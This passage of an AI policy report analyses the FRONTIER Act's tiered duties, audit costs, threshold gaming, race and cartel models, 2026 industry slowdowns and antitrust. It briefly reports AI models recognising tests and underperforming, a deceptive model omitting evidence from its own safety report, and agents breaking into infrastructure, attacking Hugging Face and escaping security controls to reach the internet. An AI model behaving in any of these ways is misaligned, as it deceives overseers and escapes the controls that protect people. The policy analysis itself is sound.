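The most detailed attempt to match duties to a developer's size is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the US Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would cover anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would add duties as revenue and spending on AI development rise. Both figures would cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

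| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | What the developer must do or buy | Companies, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | A public report on each new or substantially changed model; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to 12 |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | All of the above, a safety framework, a yearly independent audit, and registration for a fee | 6 to 10 |
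| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above, and continuous assessment by a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months | 5 to 7 |

The top tier would probably include the five leading developers, and perhaps Amazon and Microsoft. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, called the bill's targets a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

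The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. If it costs $300,000 to $600,000, like the limited audits described earlier, a company at the bottom of the large tier would pay 0.09% to 0.18% of its yearly development spending of $333 million. Its revenue could be as low as $17 million a year, in which case the audit would cost 1.8% to 3.6% of revenue. Such a company would already depend on investors for almost all its spending, so the audit is unlikely to bankrupt it.

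The FRONTIER Act would be stricter for some small companies than the state laws it is meant to replace. A start-up with $100 million in yearly revenue and $1 billion of development spending would need an audit under the Act but not in Illinois. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $300 million on AI development over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the Act.

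The bill partly accounts for the shortage of evaluators. The top tier's duty to hire a verifier starts no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first verifier with room for a client. But a single verifier with room for one client would start that one-year wait for all five to seven companies. To get a licence, a verifier has to show that it is independent of the AI industry, which may exclude some experienced evaluators. It can lose the licence if a model it has verified proves unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers good reason to be strict, and also to demand more tests than are useful.

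Congress is unlikely to pass the bill soon. Six members of the House introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record last updated in September, lists no action after the House sent it to two committees that day. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support, and that President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the next Congress to be keener on regulation, but points out that any law would still have to survive a presidential veto.

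Until then, the state laws remain in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as the kind the bill would override. The June draft of the bill would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July summary mentions no time limit.

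### Staying just below the line

A company that crosses a threshold takes on the whole cost at once. Suppose developers with revenue above $500 million must pay for an audit that costs $1 million a year. If a developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit and its revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, it earns an extra $200,000 but has to pay for the audit. It is better off staying below $500 million unless it can reach about $510 million. If it keeps only 1%, it has to reach about $600 million.

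Some American companies kept the value of their shares just below the threshold for a fuller financial audit. AI developers have less reason to stay below a revenue threshold because they grow so fast. A company whose revenue doubles every year goes from $500 million to $510 million in about ten days and to $600 million in just over three months. DeepSeek's revenue of $400 million to $500 million a year puts it close to the $500 million threshold, but it would be strange for it to turn away customers to save $1 million.

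A developer that wanted to stay below the large tier could adjust its accounts more easily than its growth. It might split itself into several companies, which is why the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates. It might also classify some of its AI spending as something else. The bill tries to prevent this by counting money spent on AI development however the company treats it for tax or financial reporting. Spending on security and evaluation counts too, so a company near the threshold would have a small incentive to test less. Three years of the high testing budget would total $123 million, or 12% of the spending needed to reach the large tier.

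Lawmakers could remove the jump by charging every developer a percentage of its revenue and using the money to pay for audits. At 0.1%, a company with $50 million in revenue would pay $50,000, one with $500 million would pay $500,000, and one with $10 billion would pay $10 million. No company could save much by staying just below a given size. The largest companies would pay for most of the smaller companies' audits, and they would object to this.

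### A small company with a dangerous model

Thresholds based on computing power assume that a dangerous model takes a lot of computing to train. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

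DeepSeek V3 was among the best models in the world when it came out in December 2024, but training it took only a thirtieth of the computing that the American threshold allows and a third of what the European one does. V3 wasn't dangerous by today's standards. But if the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations now will take only 10²⁶ in two years, and a developer could then produce it without exceeding the American threshold.

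The FRONTIER Act would make this worse over time, because the official in charge could raise its thresholds but never lower them. The bill requires that official to consider advances in efficiency when setting the thresholds, but more efficient training is a reason to lower the computing threshold. The bill also counts the operations used in a model's original training and later modifications, but does not mention those used to train another model whose answers served as training data. A developer that trained a small model on a large one's answers could therefore stay well below the computing threshold.

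Revenue is a weak guide too. The large and very large tiers require both high spending and some revenue, so a start-up with $20 billion from investors and no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier. When it released a model, it would have to publish a report that included the results of any risk assessments under its framework. But the bill doesn't require a company in that tier to have a framework, so the report could truthfully contain no results. A company that had just grown into the large tier would have 90 days before it needed an auditor, and it could release a model in that time.

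A better rule would base testing requirements on what a model can do. Every developer above a low computing threshold would run a set of standard benchmarks, and only those with a model close to a dangerous level of capability would have to pay for more testing. Most small companies would need only the initial screening, which is cheap, since one pass through nine agent benchmarks costs about $4,400 per model.

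Such a rule would be easier to cheat. A developer that ran its own screening could make little effort to get the model to perform well, and some models can recognise a test and underperform. The government would therefore have to repeat the screening on a sample of models. Even if no one cheated, the occasional small company with a very capable model could afford the high testing budget only if tests became cheaper or someone else helped.

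### Sharing tests and results

If twelve developers share a suite that costs $400,000 to build, each pays about $33,000. If they also share one $1.9 million uplift trial, each pays about $158,000 for it. In the middle budget, where four companies already share the trial, these two changes would reduce the total from $5.1 million to $4.4 million.

Sharing the cost of tests would mainly help the leading developers. New tests and uplift trials account for $11.6 million of the high budget, so if five leaders split that cost equally, each would save about $9.3 million a year. A company on the low budget would save nothing, because it already relies on existing tests. Almost all of its $1.2 million goes on staff, monitoring and an audit, which are harder to share.

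Developers behind the leaders benefit mainly from the leaders' older tests. A leader may be reluctant to share a suite it paid for, especially with a competitor, and the next suite won't get built if every developer waits for another to build it. Each additional company with a copy also makes a leak more likely, and a set of virology questions, for example, is useful only while models haven't trained on the answers. An independent body could hold the questions and run the tests for everyone, but each developer would then have to trust it with an unreleased model.

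Developers can benefit from sharing test results as well as tests. A start-up that builds on an open-weight model could use the original developer's results as a starting point and test only what it had changed. This would greatly reduce the cost of testing if, for example, the start-up had only improved the model's Portuguese. Relying on the earlier results would be unsafe if the start-up had removed the model's refusals or trained it on laboratory work, so a regulator would have to define which changes require new tests. The FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write such a definition.

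### Testing at public expense

Governments could test smaller companies' models for free. In the middle budget, test runs, red-teaming and an audit cost $1.46 million per developer. Paying for all three for the seven or so developers just behind the frontier would cost about $10.2 million a year, roughly the entire budget of the American government's testing centre.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a public programme at the US Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration already does some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. A permanent programme could test a model whose developer had no budget for testing, including an open-weight model from a foreign company that ignored American rules.

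Some voters would object to paying for tests at companies worth billions of dollars. The government could limit the free service to companies below a certain revenue, though that would create another threshold that companies have a reason to stay under. It could also charge developers, as the FRONTIER Act would do for its public register, with fees high enough to cover the cost of running it.

Public money wouldn't by itself produce more evaluators, and free evaluations could lengthen the queue, because companies that now test very little would ask for full ones. Small developers would do best if the government reserved places in the queue for them, since it would otherwise examine the most capable models first.

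### One audit for several governments

A developer that sells everywhere may eventually need an audit for Illinois, another for the federal government and outside evaluations for Europe. Suppose four governments each required a separate $1 million audit. The middle budget of $5.1 million includes one audit, so the other three would raise it to $8.1 million. If all four governments accepted the same audit, with a $100,000 supplement for each government after the first, the total would be $5.4 million.

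Smaller companies would gain the most relative to their spending, and evaluators would have more time for other clients. Large developers like the idea too. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to California's governor proposing that the state treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

The governments would first have to agree on what the audit covers. Kodama and Chen list harmful manipulation among the risks in the EU's Code, but not among those in California's law. Europeans can't use an audit of whether a company follows its own framework to determine whether a new model is dangerous. Therefore, either a common audit would have to meet the strictest requirement on each point, making it more expensive than any single government's audit, or some governments would have to accept less than they require now.

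Developers might also get audited in the country with the most lenient auditors and use the result everywhere else. Governments could prevent this by accepting audits only from bodies that they had all approved. Countries would still have to do some testing themselves, because a government that uses classified material to test cyber abilities won't show that material to foreign auditors.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce duplication within the United States by replacing state rules with federal ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how strong the federal rules are. Senator Maria Cantwell opposes overriding state law if the national standard is too weak.

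### Letting AI do the paperwork

Documentation is the part of compliance that grows least with the size of a company. In The Future Society's 2023 estimate, it made up 44% of the total compliance cost for the smaller model and 25% for the larger one. If AI did three quarters of the documentation work at negligible cost, the total would fall by 33% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger.

Current models can do much of this work, such as drafting a framework, sorting incident records, and turning one set of test results into reports for several governments. They can also help with incident reporting, where deadlines vary widely. The EU's Code allows two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, New York allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. A small company can track these deadlines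 with software and doesn't need its own legal department to do it.

A model can also write a convincing report on tests that nobody ran properly. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly making false statements in their reports on models, but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that signed an inaccurate draft without checking it might claim that excuse. Someone at the company still has to compare the text with the evidence, so automation doesn't remove the cost of that person's time.

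Regulators may also be tempted to require more paperwork if it is cheap to produce. If every developer submits 2,000 pages, officials will need AI to read them, and a serious warning could go unnoticed. If a developer uses the model under assessment to write its own safety report, a deceptive model could leave out evidence against itself, so a different model or a person should write that report.

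### Do large developers want these rules?

Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Critics of AI safety laws say large developers support the laws because they can afford the costs and their smaller rivals can't.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. Companies that already have lawyers, safety teams and products on the market find a licence easier to get than newcomers do. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The next month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

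The economic motive also exists, at least in theory. In the earlier example of a market with five frontier developers, when one left, each of the other four gained $5.2 billion a year.

But a company that sincerely believed AI was dangerous would also support such a rule, so support doesn't prove a wish to harm competitors. Altman said at the same hearing that regulation should fall on the leading companies and not on small start-ups. The laws that followed exempt most small firms from their costly parts. SB 53 costs Anthropic more than it costs a start-up with $100 million in revenue, which doesn't have to publish a framework.

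Many large companies have also fought these laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required yearly audits for developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend millions on advertisements against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. This opposition suggests that safety rules don't clearly benefit the largest developers.

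A company's opposition to a strict law doesn't settle the matter either, because the company may then help write a mild one that suits its own practices. Senator Thom Tillis told Roll Call that regulation should begin with industry standards, some of which Congress could then make law. The FRONTIER Act's frameworks would have to draw on widely accepted industry practices, which the largest developers have done most to create. If the government's minimum requirements described the procedures of a company with thousands of employees, a company with 100 would struggle to meet them even if it paid the same price for its audit.

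The charge of regulatory capture is weak against the current laws. In the market of seven smaller developers described earlier, the middle budget had about a 6% chance of driving one out, and the leaders would gain little from losing a competitor so far behind them. The charge would be much stronger against a rule that made every developer wait for an outside examination before release, if there were too few evaluators and the largest companies were examined first.

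## Do fewer developers make it easier to agree on safety?

Having fewer developers makes a safety agreement easier to reach and keep, but the gain is small unless someone can check that every member complies. Even two closely matched rivals can race dangerously. In September 2026, all five leading developers signed a voluntary accord under which they largely police themselves. Six weeks later, only two of them signed an international declaration.

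The simplest argument for having few developers is that an agreement is easier to negotiate. Five companies form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, and twelve form 66. Each extra company also brings its own investors and lawyers, and could refuse to agree. The other arguments are that a company with fewer rivals may have less reason to cut corners and less to gain from breaking a promise.

### A race in which the first to finish wins

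Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the temptation to cut corners nine years before ChatGPT came out. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
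3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, that point rarely changes who wins, but if *μ* is 1, even the weakest team can catch up with the strongest.

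Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. Lowering *s* also adds a risk *ε* of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as teams are added because each team is less likely to win and so to suffer from its own recklessness, while recklessness improves its chance of winning by as much with ten teams as with two.

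If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. Adding teams makes a team of a given strength take more risk, but it also makes the winner more likely to be a strong team, which takes less risk.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the best team always wins. It chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. With *n* teams, that lead averages *μ*/(*n* + 1), so extra teams tend to reduce both the lead and the safety level.

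The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams with the greatest enmity, *e* = 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | With 5 teams | With 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill matters little (*μ* = 2)** | | | |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| **Skill matters a lot (*μ* = 10)** | | | |
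| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 1.3% | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 22% | 38% |

When skill matters little, adding teams increases the danger, whatever they know about capabilities. When skill matters a lot, extra teams add danger if everyone's capability is public, but make no difference if teams know no one's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, but ten are more dangerous than either. Armstrong and colleagues note that adding teams can reduce the risk in this last case, but they doubt that splitting teams up would help, because the new teams would remember each other's capabilities.

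Going from five teams to four lowers the risk less than the table might suggest. At *μ* = 2, the risk falls from 60% to 50% if the teams know nothing, and from 67% to about 60% in the other two cases.

Reducing enmity can lower the risk as much as removing teams. When the teams know nothing, the risk is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), so halving *e* has the same effect as halving *n*. With five teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, halving *e* would lower the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging teams.

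They also find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This is a problem for proposals that developers publish the results of capability tests, since rivals could learn from the results how close the race is. But the paper's model cannot represent the evidence outside evaluators could provide that a rival is keeping its safeguards in place. Developers already know a good deal about each other's public models from benchmarks, so the case in which everyone's capability is known is probably the closest to reality.

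These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, and it leaves out anything that rewards a company for being careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such a reward in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, competition for staff can raise safety standards, and a market with fewer employers would have less of that competition. But the evidence is his own account, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

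### When it pays to keep a promise

Real developers also compete repeatedly, with several releases a year, so each can respond to what the others did last time. Economists who study price-fixing have a textbook condition for when an agreement between such rivals will last.

Suppose *n* equal firms agree on a high price and together earn a profit of *π* in each period, so that each gets *π*/*n*. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole *π* once. A price war follows, and nobody earns anything again. Let *δ* be the weight a firm puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the agreement is worth *π*/*n* + *δπ*/*n* + *δ*²*π*/*n* + …, which adds up to *π*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)), and cheating is worth *π*. Keeping it therefore pays if

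*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The firms need a *δ* of at least 0.50 if there are two, 0.67 if there are three, 0.80 if there are five and 0.90 if there are ten. Firms in a larger group must be more patient because each gets a smaller share by cooperating, while a firm that cheats still takes everything.

A safety agreement has a similar structure, since all the developers might prefer a slower race but each could gain by speeding up. Speeding up is harder to notice than a price cut, because customers can see prices but outsiders can't easily see how fast a company is training its next model. The "period" in the formula is the time it takes the other companies to notice cheating. If a company values profit a year from now at 80% of profit today, two companies can keep an agreement even if cheating stays hidden for about three years. Five companies have to notice within a year, and ten within about five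 and a half months. Faster detection can therefore make up for having more companies.

OpenAI's own slowdown shows how hard it could be to detect one. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), OpenAI cut the chips it gave to its Astra-class models by 59.2% in one week of August for safety reasons. It gave its other models 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. An inspector who could see only the total, for example from electricity use, would hardly have noticed the slowdown and could not have told it apart from a false one. To check a promise to slow down, inspectors would need to know which models were using the chips.

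They would also need a promise precise enough to check. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that companies can learn what their competitors are doing. Researchers still have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so companies that signed an agreement on acceptable risk could honestly disagree about whether they had kept it.

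AI also differs from the textbook case, in which a company that cheats gains a single period's profit. A developer that secretly pressed ahead might gain a lead its rivals could never close, particularly if its models were already helping to build the next ones. If cheating has a probability *q* of securing the whole market permanently, and otherwise ends in the same price war, the condition becomes 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *δ* + *qδ*. The table shows the result for very patient companies, with *δ* = 0.95.

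| Chance that cheating wins the market for good | Largest group that can keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 companies |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 50% | None |

The number of developers matters most in the middle of this table. At 20%, an agreement between four companies lasts, but one between five collapses. Even a dozen companies could maintain an agreement near the top of the table, while no two companies could at the bottom.

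In one respect, a safety agreement should be easier to keep than a price-fixing one. A company that breaks a price agreement risks only its profits, but a company that races recklessly could also suffer from the disaster it causes. The more seriously its managers take that danger, the less they will expect to gain by cheating.

### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had broken into its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for about two weeks, according to 凤凰网. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company was moving resources towards safety. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

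In September, Amodei published the first of his two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

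- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. It probably helped that so few people had to decide, since a dozen chief executives would have been less likely to agree in one Saturday. But endorsing a slower pace is easy, and it doesn't set a limit that anyone can check.

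Anthropic later took steps with specific dates and numbers. On 30 November, Amodei said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He called this a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it. OpenAI, by contrast, had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its security controls and reached the internet. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models.

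Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that finished four such models a year would spend eight weeks of the year waiting under the 14-day rule, and 34 to 51 weeks under the longer one. It could keep using its older models for research in the meantime, but if it alone waited that long, its rivals would gain a large advantage. This may be why Anthropic is starting with two weeks.

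### Who signed what

All five leading developers supported the White House accord of 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers audits, internal controls and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms more critically, as instructions to developers to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

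On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It calls for fast results on transparency, incident reporting and verification, but sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained the agreement was too weak.

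The Turkish news agency Anadolu lists the signatories of the Paris Call in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. More companies signed the Paris Call than the White House accord, but they included only two of the five leading developers. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not sign.

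The number of leading developers was the same on both occasions, so it can't explain the difference. The host may matter more, since the American government has far more power over these five companies than France does. A company's absence doesn't prove that it objected to the text, and the Paris Call is still open to new signatories.

### Competition law

A small group of companies that agrees to slow down may be breaking competition law. Competition authorities are wary of agreements between competitors to limit output, because scarcity can raise prices and leave customers with worse products. They are especially wary when there are few competitors, because a small group can more easily keep prices high, just as it can more easily keep a safety promise.

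*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways AI companies could cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, setting technical standards, and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and six companies already share information through the Frontier Model Forum. A joint pause is legally riskier than shared testing because it directly limits output. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of legal action can discourage companies from cooperating, and proposes legal protection for safety work.

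That fear now has some basis. In September 2026, customers' lawyers could cite a slowdown, and a new lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally coordinated it, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The story appeared nine days after the companies publicly endorsed a slower pace. A lawsuit is only an accusation, and companies may lawfully slow down for their own reasons. But closer coordination makes it harder to show that each company decided alone.

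AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

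The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could be very profitable. If each of the five frontier companies in the earlier market example cut its $10 billion in fixed costs by 10%, and customers kept buying as much, its yearly profit would rise from $1.7 billion to $2.7 billion. A slowdown would also tend to preserve the existing ranking of companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called to slow it down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

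A broad antitrust exemption may not be necessary for most safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Companies could also avoid the antitrust problem if a government set the pace of development, since each would then be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

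### Fewer sites to guard and inspect

Having fewer developers could also make an agreement easier to enforce, because a thief needs to steal a model's weights from only one company. If each developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 46% with twelve developers, 23% with five and 10% with two.

That calculation assumes that attackers don't react. If they spread the same effort over five targets instead of twelve, the yearly chance of theft from each might rise from 5% to 12%, and the chance of at least one theft would be 47%, no better than before. Having fewer developers would then help only if each one spent more on its defences. Having fewer developers would also do nothing to protect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

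With five developers instead of twelve, inspectors would have more than twice as much time for each company, but a larger company usually takes longer to inspect. If two developers merged and kept all their models, staff and data centres, the inspectors would save little work beyond some duplicate paperwork.

The number of developers also doesn't reliably indicate how many sites inspectors would have to visit, because one company may train models in several rented data centres. If a developer left the market and its rivals took over its chips, inspectors would have just as many data centres to visit. A single national or international project, as some have proposed, would reduce the number of sites only if it also moved the chips into fewer data centres.

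### Close rivals and holdouts

Two companies can compete as intensely as ten. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, not directly on how many teams are behind it. At *e* = 1, two equal teams take no precautions, while a leader 0.8 points ahead of nine rivals chooses a safety level of 80%. Removing the eight weakest rivals would not change that level. A merger between the top two teams would help much more if the third team was well behind.

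An agreement also has to hold even if a capable developer refuses to join. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider partial agreements, but their simplest case, in which nobody knows anyone's capability, is easy to extend to them. Suppose *μ* = 2, *e* = 1, and four of five teams promise complete safety and keep their promise. The fifth team's chance of winning is then about 1/5 + (1 − *s*)/2. It does best by choosing a safety level of *s* = 0.7, which gives it a 35% chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 0.35 × 0.3, or 10.5%, compared with 60% when all five race.

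In this example, the agreement still reduces the risk despite one holdout, but it may not last. Each member's chance of winning falls from 20% to about 16%, and each could do better for itself by cutting its precautions too. If all four did, the risk would return to 60%.

The developers most likely to hold out against a safety agreement are outside the United States. If American companies stopped development completely and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro kept up its pace, it would match their best public models in about three months. If the American companies halved their speed instead, it would take about six months. The real lead could be longer, because American companies have stronger unreleased models and Chinese developers might slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

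Amodei rejects a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Cotra thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably require industry-wide standards that include companies abroad. By late November, according to Amodei's second essay, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help each government learn of an accident in the other country, but it wouldn't limit what either country's companies train.

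## Do fewer developers mean shared flaws and weaker checks?

Having fewer developers would weaken the checks AI companies place on one another. It would increase the risk of shared flaws less than one might expect, because the leading companies' models already make many of the same mistakes.

### One flaw, many users

In a monoculture, many users depend on the same or similar models, so one flaw affects them all. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop.

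Suppose two models each fail at a task with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. The chance that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.1, both models fail 1% of the time when their failures are independent and 6.4% of the time when *ρ* is 0.6. When *ρ* is 1, both fail 10% of the time, so the second model adds no protection.

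Having fewer developers raises the chance that a flaw affects everyone at once, though it doesn't in itself raise the average number of people affected. If every model has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, 10% of users are exposed on average, whether they all use one model or are divided among five. But the chance that all of them are exposed is 10% with a single model and only 1 in 100,000 with five independent ones. This matters for harms that society can absorb only if they are partial. For example, if a fifth of hospitals lose their software, patients can go to the others, but they can't if every hospital loses it.

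### When everyone uses the better algorithm

A monoculture can do harm even when nothing fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, for any level of staff accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people, on average, if both relied on their staff.

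The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. And a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the staff, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own staff. With a shared ranking, whoever hires second always gets the second choice, whereas an independent ranking's first choice is often still available.
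2. If the algorithm is accurate enough, each firm prefers it whatever the other does.
3. Somewhere in between, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method.
4. At that point, a firm using its own staff would do better if its rival used staff too, because the rival would take the best candidate less often. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm.
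5. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm strictly prefers it, and they still end up worse off.

The theorem applies to people who choose from a common pool. It doesn't cover two hospitals that ask the same model about different patients, because they aren't competing for anything. A closer match in AI safety would be two evaluators who each have time to investigate one suspected flaw and who ask the same model which flaws look most serious.

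Raghavan himself now thinks critics have exaggerated the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the theorem compares a shared algorithm with fully independent judgements, which is unrealistic because hiring managers share biases and different algorithms learn from overlapping data. When firms are free to choose their method, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and usually the gap is much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a single system that averaged many algorithms' scores chose better candidates than the same algorithms did separately.

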